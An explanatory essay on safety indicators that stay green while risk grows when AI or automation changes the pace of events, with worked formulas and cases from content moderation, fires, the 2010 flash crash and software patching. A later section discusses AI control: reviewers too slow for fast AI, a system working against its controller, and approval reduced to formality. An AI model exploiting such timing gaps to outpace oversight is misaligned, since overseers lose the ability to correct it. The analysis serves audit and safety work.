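# Safety indicators that stop tracking risk when AI changes the speed of events

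## How an indicator can stay green while the risk grows

A safety indicator is a number or status that people watch to judge whether a risk is under control. Fire departments watch how long their engines take to arrive, and social media companies watch how quickly they deal with complaints. Many indicators are reliable only while events move at a familiar speed, often the speed at which people type, travel or fill in forms. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change that speed, and an indicator may then keep showing good results while the risk grows.

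Suppose the moderators at a social media company have promised to deal within 24 hours with every post that users report as illegal or dangerous. They keep the promise, so the dashboard reads 100 percent. When the company set the deadline, a harmful post typically took four or five days to reach its audience, so removing it within a day spared most of the people who would otherwise have seen it. Now automated accounts repost such material so fast that it reaches most of its audience in three hours. The moderators work as before and the dashboard still reads 100 percent, but most removals come after most of the harm.

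The safety indicator in this case is the share of reports that the team handles on time. The user's report is the reference event, which is the event that starts, stops or paces the clock behind an indicator. The company also relies on a timing assumption, a belief about how fast something happens that must be true for the indicator to mean what its users think it means. Here the assumption is that harmful posts take days to reach their audience, though perhaps nobody ever wrote it down. Once that assumption is false, the indicator stops tracking the risk, which is called decoupling. Decoupling is silent when the indicator shows no change.

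The case is invented, but real removals can come just as late, even when they sound prompt. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed the Facebook posts of 2,551 US news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, the posts that disappeared had been up for a median of 21 hours. Facebook posts in general collected 90 percent of their likes, shares and comments within 30 hours. The researchers estimated that removal prevented only 21 percent of the engagement the deleted posts would have drawn. The 21-hour figure is approximate because they checked each post once a day and could have missed posts that vanished between checks. They also studied a single month and did not examine AI, so their data cannot show whether posts had begun to spread faster.

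### Four ways to depend on human speed

An indicator can depend on human speed because it compares a response with a harm, periodically samples something that changes, treats a human pace as a sign that an actor is human or honest, or corrects for a known delay in the data.

Firefighting is an example of how response time can be compared with the speed of a harm. *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics* (Kerber, 2012) reports that US crews took about 6.4 minutes on average to reach a burning one- or two-family house after the emergency call, and that this average barely changed between 2006 and 2009. Kerber, an engineer at the testing company UL, also burned six living rooms, lighting each with a candle on the sofa. The three rooms with modern foam-filled sofas reached flashover, when everything combustible in the room ignites, in under five minutes. Of the three rooms with older,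 cotton-padded sofas, two took about half an hour to reach flashover and one never reached it.

Kerber allows two minutes for someone to notice the fire and call, so the crew arrives more than eight minutes after ignition. With the old sofa, that left about twenty minutes before flashover. With the new one, the room has already flashed over, though the average arrival time is still 6.4 minutes. The test rooms had a wide opening that fed the fire with air. In a closed house, Kerber expects crews to find either a room past flashover or a fire short of oxygen that flares up when someone lets air in. Furniture makers, not AI, changed the pace of these fires. The same arrival time can also carry a different risk in different places. When SwRI (2020), the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, burned rooms with furnishings from three countries, the American and French rooms flashed over in five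 to six minutes and the British one in 22, so a crew arriving after eight minutes would reach the British room 14 minutes before flashover but the other two after it.

Imagine a car that is inspected once a year and has tyres that last 40,000 kilometres. If the owner drives 10,000 kilometres a year, the tyres wear out in four years, and the inspector sees them several times along the way. Then the owner starts to use the car as a taxi and drives 100,000 kilometres a year. The tyres now go bald in under five months, but the inspection certificate is still valid for twelve. The yearly interval suited the slower rate of wear. Many garages avoid this problem by servicing cars after a set distance instead of a set time. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a model every few months or after every large gain in ability.

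Online shops sometimes use speed to tell people from programs. If a ticket buyer enters a name, address and card number in half a second, the shop's software blocks the sale, because nobody types that fast. The rule works as long as the programs that buy up tickets fill in the form faster than a person could. A program that pauses between keystrokes gets through, while the rule may block an honest customer whose browser fills in the form automatically. AI can therefore break this timing assumption by acting more slowly as well as faster.

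Evidence from online surveys suggests caution about how often machines really pass for people. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that AI chatbots could infiltrate such surveys. But according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), a later study found text that was probably not human in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16 percent of 400 responses. The chatbots the researchers tested on the survey beat human respondents on nearly all measures, but the suspect answers were poor, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The study judged the text of the responses, not their speed. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot test. The result dates from April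 2026, and the study's lead author told Retraction Watch that even a forecast a couple of months ahead would be uncertain.

A school office can correct for a known delay in reporting. Parents call when a child is ill, and the secretary has learned that half of the calls come in by nine o'clock. If 10 parents have called by then, the secretary tells the kitchen to expect 20 absences. Then the school introduces an app, and nine in ten parents report before nine. On a day with 20 absences, the secretary now counts 18 reports and doubles them to 36. If parents had started reporting later instead, doubling would have given too low an estimate.

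Health authorities make a more careful version of this correction, called nowcasting. *Nowcasting the COVID-19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) used data on past patients to estimate the gap between first symptoms and official report, and from that, how many people were already ill but not yet in the data. The median gap in April 2020 was seven days. The model lets the gap change over time, which matters because a correction based on last month's gap goes wrong in the same way as the secretary's doubling.

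### Why the failure is silent

Many indicators, such as fire crews' arrival times and moderators' on-time rates, measure the defender's own activity and not the fire or the post. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, point out that platforms' transparency reports typically give the time from a notice to the platform's action. This measures how quickly the platform responds to a complaint but leaves out how long the content was online before it. If posts began to spread ten times faster, the notice-to-action time could stay the same. Counting removals has the same weakness, as Goldstein and colleagues argue, because the count does not show how many people had already seen each post.

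Other indicators count only the cases that somebody caught. Suppose bots attempt 100 purchases a month at the ticket shop, which blocks 90 of them. The next month, bots that type at a human pace attempt another 100 purchases, and all of them go through. The log still shows 90 blocked purchases, but the share of bot purchases that the shop blocks has fallen from 90 percent to 45. Fans may later complain that tickets sold out in minutes, but someone then has to trace the complaints back to the typing rule.

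People can also silence a warning themselves. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes how operators did this at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released toxic methyl isocyanate in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. The plant was losing money, and the operators turned the unit off, most likely to save costs. They also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed any chance of an early warning that the temperature was rising.

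When the tank was kept cold and the alarm was set low, the old threshold gave staff time to act before the chemical became much hotter. After the change, even a working alarm would have stayed quiet as the tank warmed, leaving less time to act once it sounded. At Bhopal people raised the threshold, whereas the moderation team's 24 hours stayed the same while conditions changed. In either case, someone who watches only the alarm or only the dashboard cannot tell that anything has changed.

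Bhopal had other warnings. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and a similar accident the year before had killed one person. So evidence of a risk can exist even when an indicator doesn't show it. But collecting more metrics doesn't guarantee finding that evidence. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA's Space Shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month, and Leveson reports that none of them helped to predict the loss.

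### Goodhart's law and ordinary deterioration

A more familiar explanation for misleading indicators is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's original version, from 1975, was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) likewise speaks of a Goodhart effect when optimization causes this breakdown. In the moderation team, this would happen if managers rewarded on-time handling and staff started closing difficult reports at hour 23 without reading them.

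A timing assumption can fail without any such pressure. The moderators may be conscientious and never look at the dashboard, but it will still mislead their managers. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the indicator would still mislead if nobody had a stake in its value. The fire crews' indicator would. The distinction also affects the remedy. An organization can sometimes weaken a Goodhart effect by keeping its targets secret or changing them often, but neither step fixes a timing assumption that fails because foam sofas burn quickly.

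The two problems overlap. One variant that Manheim and Garrabrant describe is a change of regime, in which a measure tracks the goal differently under extreme conditions. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. A broken timing assumption is also a change of regime, but it is caused by an outside development, whereas the change they describe is caused by selection on the measure itself. A ticket tout who learns the shop's typing rule and sets a program to stay just inside it both exploits a measure and breaks a timing assumption.

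Ordinary deterioration is a different problem. Leveson's list of the ways accidents arise during operations has separate entries for controls that degrade over time and an environment that changes over time. A smoke alarm with a dead battery has degraded, and anyone can discover this by pressing the test button. But an inspector who went through the moderation team's 24-hour process would find every part working as it did on the first day. Bhopal had plenty of deterioration too, and Leveson (2026) blames inadequate maintenance, along with flawed design and economic pressure, for undermining the plant's many layers of protection. But a technician who tested the alarm against its raised threshold would have found nothing to repair.

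### The error can run either way

AI can speed up the harm, the defence or the reporting, and the direction of the indicator's error depends on which. Faster harm makes an indicator such as the on-time rate understate the risk, while a faster defence can make it overstate the risk. Suppose the social media company installs an AI filter that removes most harmful posts within a minute, before any user has reported them. The reports that reach the team are about ambiguous posts, which take longer to judge, so the on-time rate falls from 100 percent to 85 percent even though fewer people see harmful posts. A manager who trusts the indicator might well switch the filter off.

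Faster reporting can produce a false alarm. In *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Li and White (2021) simulated epidemics in which the average delay between symptoms and report fell from nine days to four. Their model allows for the change, but a health authority that kept correcting for nine days would add patients who were already in the count, and could see a surge that was not happening. AI might shorten such delays by drafting reports for busy doctors, or lengthen them by giving an office too much material to check. Both effects are plausible, but neither the simulation nor the school office example is evidence that they have happened.

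Several speeds can also change at once. If the moderation team cuts its handling time from 24 hours to 12 while the time a post takes to reach most of its audience falls from 48 hours to 6, the dashboard shows that the team has become twice as fast. Counting from the moment of posting, though, the team used to take half as long as a post took to reach most of its audience, and it now takes twice as long.

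## Writing down the timing assumption and calculating the margin

When the designers of a chemical plant rely on a person to answer an alarm, they need to know whether that person will have enough time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, checked this for a plant that makes para-xylene, an ingredient of polyester. In one part of the plant, gas normally leaves a compressor at 62°C, an alarm sounds at 80°C, and the equipment can stand no more than 120°C. They estimated how fast the gas would heat up after a fault, calculated how long it would take to rise from 80°C to 120°C, and checked the answer against a computer simulation. They did the same for a pressure alarm and a liquid-level alarm. Industry guidance recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. In all three cases the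 plant would have reached its limit well before that, so the alarms did not qualify as effective protection, even if a log showed that operators had answered every alarm.

The same comparison works for other safety indicators that depend on timing. It takes six steps:

1. Name the harm. For the social media company's moderation team, the harm is that people see a dangerous post. A report waiting in a queue is not itself the harm.
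2. Name the event that starts the clock. The team's clock starts when a user reports the post, but the harm starts when the first person sees it. If the two differ, write down both.
3. Write the timing assumption as a sentence with a number and a source, such as "Half of the people who will ever see a harmful post see it within 72 hours, according to our sample from last March." If nobody can find a source, write that the number is a guess.
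4. Measure how fast the harm happens now and how long the response takes now.
5. Calculate the result, with the formula that fits the indicator.
6. Record what would change the result, for example how fast posts would have to spread before the deadline was no longer good enough.

Even engineers measure process safety time from different events. The international standard that Akintoye and Harrow cite defines it as starting at the fault, but their own formula starts at the alarm. Between the fault and the alarm, the gas warms by 18 of the 58 degrees that separate normal operation from the limit. If the gas warms steadily, almost a third of the available time passes before the alarm sounds. The definition in *Operator Response Time*, from the engineering industry association EEMUA, also starts at the alarm. That makes sense for judging what an operator can do, but measuring how quickly the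 danger develops requires starting at the fault.

The speed of the harm is difficult to measure because the response interrupts it. If moderators remove a post after a day, no one can observe how many people would have seen it in a week. Goldstein and colleagues predicted how much engagement deleted Facebook posts would have drawn. They tested their method on 10,000 posts that had stayed up, according to the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. Akintoye and Harrow used a simulation to estimate how long a compressor takes to overheat, which avoided overheating a real one.

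### Comparing the response with the harm

For an indicator that compares a response with a harm, the basic calculation is the timing margin:

timing margin = H ÷ R

H, the harm time, is how long it takes for a stated share of the harm to occur if nobody acts. R is the full delay from the start of the harm to effective action. If the margin is below 1, that share of the harm occurs before effective action.

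If the stated share is one half, the harm time is the half-life, h, the time in which half of the remaining harm occurs. The half-life also gives a more informative result:

share of harm before action = 1 − 2^(−R/h)

Here R/h is the number of half-lives that pass before anyone acts. Half of the harm is still to come after one half-life, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three.

Suppose the moderation team faces a milder change than in the opening example. A harmful post had a half-life of 72 hours when the company set its 24-hour deadline, and automated reposting has since cut this to 12 hours. Suppose also that somebody reports each post as soon as it goes up and the team always takes the full 24 hours, so R is 24. The share of harm that comes before removal was originally 1 − 2^(−24/72), or about 21 percent. It is now 1 − 2^(−24/12), or 75 percent, although the team still handles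 every report on time.

In practice, users take time to notice a post and report it. If each report comes 12 hours after the post goes up, R is 36 hours and 87.5 percent of the harm happens within that time. If the managers then halved the team's handling time to 12 hours, the share would only fall back to 75 percent.

| Situation | Half-life | Start of harm to removal | Timing margin | Harm before removal | Reports handled on time |
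|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sets the deadline | 72 hours | 24 hours | 3 | 21% | 100% |
| Posts spread faster | 12 hours | 24 hours | 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Reports also arrive 12 hours late | 12 hours | 36 hours | 0.33 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Team then halves its handling time | 12 hours | 24 hours | 0.5 | 75% | 100% |

To get back to 21 percent, the team would have to remove each post within four hours of its appearance, eight hours before anyone reports it. Even if the team removed each post as soon as it was reported, half of the harm would already have happened. A deadline that starts at the report can't fix this, so the company would have to find the posts sooner.

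The time before a report can be much longer than the time after it. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action in 2024. But they estimated from an EU database of removals from the same year that illegal content stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok and 286 days on YouTube. They infer that much of this delay came before anyone detected or flagged the content. The comparison is rough, because platforms label very few removals as illegal content, and the two sets of figures may cover different posts.

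The formula also gives the shortest acceptable half-life, which is needed for the last step of the audit. If the company can accept half of the harm coming before removal, the half-life must be at least R. If it can accept only 30 percent, the half-life must be at least about 1.94 times R, or 47 hours when R is 24. Any estimate of the half-life will be uncertain, so it helps to try a low and a high value. If the new half-life could be anything from 8 to 18 hours, between 60 and 87.5 percent of the harm comes before a removal at 24 hours, which is above both limits.

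This holds only if the half-life stays constant as a post ages, which isn't the case for real posts. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, studied public Facebook posts in three languages. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), a typical post drew half of its engagement within three hours. With a constant half-life of three hours, nearly all of the engagement would have come within 48 hours. The actual share was 83.5 percent, so the formula would underestimate how much a late removal can still prevent.

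The error can be large. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled how posts with two political hashtags spread on Twitter. Posts tagged #climatescam had a typical half-life of about seven and a half minutes, so the half-life formula would put the share of harm avoided by removal at 24 hours near zero. In their model, the share was 29 percent, and for #americafirst it was 13 percent. The #climatescam share is this high because interest in a post fades more and more slowly, so about 14 percent of its direct offspring, such as retweets, are still to come after a day, and each of these can lead to others. An organization that has the whole curve of how harm builds up should therefore read the share off the curve, and use the half-life formula only when it knows nothing but the half-life.

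### When medians and averages mislead

A median half-life describes the typical case, but a few unusual cases may do most of the harm. In the Facebook study, the top 1 percent of English-language posts drew 58 percent of the engagement. If 99 harmful posts would each reach 1,000 people with a half-life of 72 hours, and one more would reach 150,000 people with a half-life of three hours, the median half-life is 72 hours. Applying that median to all the harm gives an estimate that 21 percent of it comes before a removal at 24 hours. Calculating the harm post by post gives 68 percent, because nearly everyone who would see the largest post has seen it by then.

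The biggest cases aren't always the fastest, though. Cybersecurity for Democracy reports that about 78 percent of the ordinary posts in Goldstein and colleagues' study reached four-fifths of their engagement within a day, while viral posts took two days. For such posts, a calculation based on the median would exaggerate how much harm comes before removal. Schneider and Rizoiu found that a fixed deadline prevented a larger share of the harm from posts that generated more reposts. An auditor therefore has to calculate the share of harm that comes before removal for each case, or for each size of case, and give the larger harms more weight.

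Average response times can also mislead. Suppose the moderation team removes half of the posts after one hour and the other half after 47 hours, an average of 24 hours. With a 12-hour half-life, the formula applied to that average says that 75 percent of the harm occurs before removal. But the share is only 6 percent for the posts removed quickly and 93 percent for the rest. If all posts are equally harmful, the true figure is therefore about 50 percent. If the slow half contains nearly all of the harm, perhaps because serious cases need more discussion, it is close to 93 percent.

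### Growth between checks

A periodic check can give an accurate picture on the day, but the risk may grow until the next one. If it grows by doubling, the formula is:

growth between checks = 2^(T/d)

T is the interval between checks and d is the doubling time. Suppose a hotel tests its water tank every 28 days for bacteria that become dangerous at 1,000 per litre. In winter the bacteria double every 14 days, so they multiply by four between tests. A reading of 200 is acceptable, because the count can grow only to 800 before the next test. In summer the bacteria double every four days, so they multiply by 128 between tests. A count of 200 could then grow to 25,600, and the water would become dangerous after about nine days, while the test certificate was still valid.

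The hotel could keep the monthly test and act on any reading above 7, or it could test every eight days, which would bring the growth between tests back to fourfold. If the laboratory takes a week to send the result, that week counts as part of T. With monthly tests in summer, this raises the growth from 128-fold to about 430-fold. Real bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of food, so the formula works only over periods when growth can continue. The same arithmetic applies to AI models tested at fixed intervals, provided the developers can say what is doubling.

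### Telling people from programs

A rule that treats human speed as a sign of an honest customer can make two errors:

false alarm rate = share of people who are faster than the threshold

miss rate = share of programs that are slower than the threshold

Suppose the online ticket shop blocks anyone who completes its form in under two seconds. Out of 1,000 attempted purchases, 900 come from people and 100 from bots. At first, 1 percent of people finish in under two seconds, because their browsers fill in the form, and 5 percent of bots take longer. The rule blocks 9 people and 95 bots. Later, 20 percent of people use automatic filling and 60 percent of bots pause between keystrokes, so the rule blocks 180 people and 40 bots. It now catches fewer than half of the bots, and more than four in five of the purchases it blocks come from people. A manager who watches only the number of blocked purchases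 might still be pleased, because it has risen from 104 to 220.

Moving the threshold reduces one error rate only by increasing the other. The sum of the two rates shows how well timing still separates people from programs, with a lower sum meaning better separation. In the example, it rises from 6 percent to 80 percent. If people and programs had exactly the same distribution of speeds, the sum would be 100 percent at every threshold, and the test would be no better than chance. The log of blocked purchases doesn't include programs that got through, so someone has to investigate a random sample of completed sales to estimate the miss rate.

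### Correcting for late reports

The school secretary who doubled the number of early phone calls was using a simple version of this formula:

estimated true count = reported count ÷ share normally reported by now

Insurers use the same idea to estimate how many past accidents nobody has claimed for yet. Their traditional technique, the chain ladder, calculates its multipliers from past reporting patterns, as *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains.

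*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) gives figures for data breaches that happened in January 2022. Organizations reported 5 of them that month and another 18 in February, so only 22 percent of the two-month total had come in by the end of January. An analyst who expected that pattern to continue would estimate 23 breaches from 5 early reports.

If organizations later report faster, the old multiplier will be too high, as it was for the school secretary. A small share also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, since one extra report in the first month raises it by almost five. A real model would therefore use many months of data, but including older months makes the estimate slower to reflect a change in the delay. One remedy is to estimate separate delays for groups that report at different speeds. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*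 describes an extension of the chain ladder that does this for regions in Brazil's disease data.

### What a speed mismatch proves

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a control can still work when the thing it controls changes faster than people can respond. They compare the typical interval between important changes to AI systems in use with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. Suppose a company updates its AI assistant every month, but a safety review takes three months. The company may still be in control, because existing restrictions may already cover what the new version can do, or because the company can hold back the update until the review is finished. For example, an assistant that can read a database but has no permission to write to it cannot directly alter the records, however capable the next version is. Conversely,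 people can have poor control over a system that hardly changes.

Control engineers define the maximum delay margin as the longest delay up to which a suitable controller can still keep a process stable. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) states that this margin is infinite for any process that is stable by itself, because such a process needs no controller. A marble in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the middle even if nobody reacts. Slow reactions matter only for processes that are unstable when left alone, such as a broom balanced on someone's palm, which falls if the hand moves too late.

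Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain how a controller can fail because it is too slow. They use STPA, a method of hazard analysis associated with Leveson's work, in which a controller watches a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. An action can be unsafe because it comes at the wrong time or lasts too long or not long enough, and they expect these errors to be especially hard to avoid when a person oversees a faster AI. A person who can't react in time has to predict what the system will do and act in advance, and predictions about a complex, fast system are likely to be poor. If the system is also working against its controller, the outcome may depend on which of them can observe, decide and act sooner. These conclusions come from reasoning about a simple control loop, so they show how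 a slow controller could fail but not how often this happens.

The two arguments are compatible. Barrett and colleagues describe a person who has to react or predict, while a restriction such as a missing database permission works without anyone reacting. A timing margin below 1 therefore shows that a reactive control comes too late to prevent the stated share of the harm, but something else may still prevent it. The assumption that existing restrictions do so also needs testing. As Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, an assistant without write access may still cause harm through people who act on its output. A record without accidents is weak evidence that the controls are adequate because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a control can become inadequate before any accident happens.

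Only those who control the timing of a change can hold it back. A developer can postpone its own update, but a moderation team cannot postpone a stranger's post unless the company reviews posts before publishing them. Even a developer may prefer not to wait if its competitors are releasing new versions. An auditor can check whether a developer waits by counting how many of its past updates went live before their safety reviews were complete.

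A similar disagreement exists about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people will struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that stop switches and rollbacks might not help, particularly when an action is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action, but recommends requiring human decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. An agent could sort thousands of emails a minute unattended but would have to wait for permission before deleting the archive. The person's slowness would not matter for the deletion, because the harm could not begin until they had decided.

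This works only if someone has identified the irreversible actions in advance and the reviewer can refuse them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that approval becomes largely a formality when reviewers lack the evidence, time or authority to intervene. A reviewer who receives 600 deletion requests an hour has six seconds for each, yet the company could truthfully report that a human approved every deletion.

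## Two cases where it has already happened: stock-market halts and software patching

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The exchanges had emergency rules for halting trading in a falling market, but none triggered because they measured the fall over a whole day.

The exchanges introduced these halts after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23 percent. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the two US market regulators, traces their history. From 1988, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, then about 12 percent, and for two hours if it fell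 400 points, about 20 percent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 the Dow hit the first trigger, by then 350 points, after losing only about 4.5 percent. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the Dow hit the second trigger and trading ended early, with a loss of about 7 percent.

Regulators and exchanges agreed that such a fall had not justified closing the market. In 1998 they raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent. They also decided that a 10 percent fall at or after 2:30 p.m. would not halt trading, so that the market could still close normally at 4 p.m.

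Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the US Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow was 3.9 percent below the previous day's close at 2:42 p.m. and 9.16 percent below it five minutes later. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day 3.2 percent down. The lowest point was just short of the 10 percent trigger, but a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading, because after 2:30 only a 20 percent fall could do so.

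The safety indicator was how far the Dow had fallen since the previous close. The timing assumption was that a fall dangerous enough to need a halt would also be large for a whole day's fall. Regulators approved the first halts in 1988 to give traders a reasonable opportunity to notice a dramatic decline and respond. In 2010 the worst of the fall took five minutes, and the halts gave traders no extra time.

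The index also hid much larger losses in individual securities. About 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent below their 2:40 price. One share opened above $40, traded at one cent and closed above $40 again. Some investors with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price drops to a certain level, may have sold their shares at absurd prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities. The day's closing figures showed little of this. More than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like those of a company, temporarily lost over half their price, but according to Schapiro, the funds' managers saw nothing unusual when they calculated that day's closing values.

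No threshold on the fall from the previous day's close can separate a sudden breakdown from a day of bad news, because the same fall could have happened in five minutes or five hours. The old 350-point trigger would have stopped trading before 2:42, since 350 points was only 3.2 percent of the Dow by then, but it would also have stopped trading on many ordinary bad days. The main US share-index future fell by more than 5 percent on 21 days between the start of 2008 and May 2010.

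### Five seconds in the futures market

A much shorter pause did trigger that afternoon in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its value depends on an index of 500 large US companies. Investors who expect the whole market to fall often sell the contract before they sell any shares, so share prices tend to follow its price.

CME's software looks for chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. If a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, the software pauses trading for five seconds. CME first developed it for thinly traded contracts at night. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, said that on May 6, 2010, the E-mini lost 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second. The software paused trading at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price began to recover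 afterwards.

The pause lasted five seconds, hardly long enough for a person to read a headline, but it let new buy orders arrive before the chain of sales could continue. In their final report, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), regulators concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and more buyers appeared. The recovery began while the largest known seller, a fund manager's program, was still selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts since 2:32 and continued to sell until 2:51.

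One event cannot show that the price would have kept falling without the pause. The pause also did not protect the share market immediately, as the Dow reached its lowest point more than a minute later. The E-mini traded only on CME's system, so the pause covered its whole market, whereas the same shares traded on many exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share. The CFTC and SEC report that some people thought this mechanism attracted buyers, while others thought it sent sell orders to exchanges with too few buyers.

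The programs involved were conventional automated trading systems, not modern AI. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) used trading records to study high-frequency traders, firms whose computers place large numbers of very fast trades. It concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash, but that their response to unusually heavy selling made prices swing more. Electronic trading had grown for almost two decades, and by April 2010 it made up about 88 percent of the volume on CME's group of exchanges. The crash is direct evidence that machine speed can make a safeguard designed for slower markets fail, but it supports a prediction about AI only by analogy.

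### A reference price that moves with the market

Regulators responded by measuring price changes over minutes. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in certain shares if their price moved by 10 percent or more in five minutes (SEC, 2010). Two years later, it approved a replacement called limit-up/limit-down (Kelley Drye, *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*, 2012).

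Under the replacement, described on the LULD Plan's website, a computer calculates the average price of each share's trades over the past five minutes and sets a band around it. Nobody can trade outside the band, which extends 5 percent above and below the average for most large companies' shares. If buyers and sellers stay stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2019.

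If a share's five-minute average is $40, nobody can sell it for less than $38. But if the price drifts from $40 to $36 over a day, the average and the minimum price fall with it, so trading never has to pause.

This rule has a timing assumption too. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly the price of two and a half minutes earlier. A share that loses 2 percent a minute therefore ends up about 5 percent below its average and reaches the edge of the band. A share that loses 1 percent a minute stays inside the band, even after falling 18 percent in 20 minutes.

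If the whole market falls that way, the market-wide halts can still stop it. The exchanges revised those halts in 2012 as well. According to *Circuit Breaker*, a reference page for traders, they now trigger when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close, and the 7 percent halt applies until 3:25 p.m. The S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow in May 2010, so the current rule would probably have stopped trading that afternoon, but only after most of the fall.

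### Patches that arrive after the attack

Software makers release patches to repair vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let an intruder into a computer system. Organizations set deadlines for installing patches, and many track the share installed on time. This share is a good sign of safety only if attackers usually take longer than the deadline to start using a flaw.

Security researchers track time-to-exploit, the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The figure is negative if attackers use the flaw before a patch exists, in which case the flaw is called a zero-day. Google's threat researchers found an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and they estimate −7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

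An agency that installed every patch exactly 14 days after release, on its deadline, would have had a compliance rate of 100 percent in 2018, 2024 and 2025. In 2018 it would have finished 49 days before the average first attack, but in 2024 it would have finished 15 days after that attack, and in 2025, 21 days after. Even if it had installed every patch immediately on release, it would have finished a week after the average first attack in 2025.

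Patching is still useful, because time-to-exploit records only the first attack on anyone, and most organizations that use the software will be attacked later or never. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more used it afterwards. An organization that patched promptly could have kept out those three. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and the compliance rate doesn't show whether there is one.

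The average also depends on the mix of flaws. Suppose attackers always use zero-days 30 days before the patch and all other flaws 20 days after it. If two flaws in ten are zero-days, the average time-to-exploit is 10 days. If five in ten are zero-days, the average drops to −5 days, although attackers have become no faster at using either kind. A similar shift in the mix may explain part of Google's series. The three flaws that attackers used most often in the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, were all zero-days. Three flaws are too few to show whether the mix affected the average, but separate averages for zero-days and other flaws could. The distinction matters for patching deadlines because a shorter deadline can prevent a first attack only if the patch comes before the attack.

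### Two kinds of intruder in one median

Mandiant also measures what happens after a break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of its investigations. Median dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a system before anyone notices them, rose from 11 days to 14. But in cases where one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds.

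| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all intrusions | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |
| Median dwell time when an outsider raised the alarm | 11 days (2024) | 25 days |
| Median time to hand-off between criminal groups | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Share of investigations with such a hand-off | 4% (2022) | 9% |

The two medians describe different attackers. Many criminals want to make money quickly, but spies want to stay hidden, as do the North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median dwell time was 122 days for both of these groups. Help Net Security attributes the rise in the overall median largely to these long intrusions.

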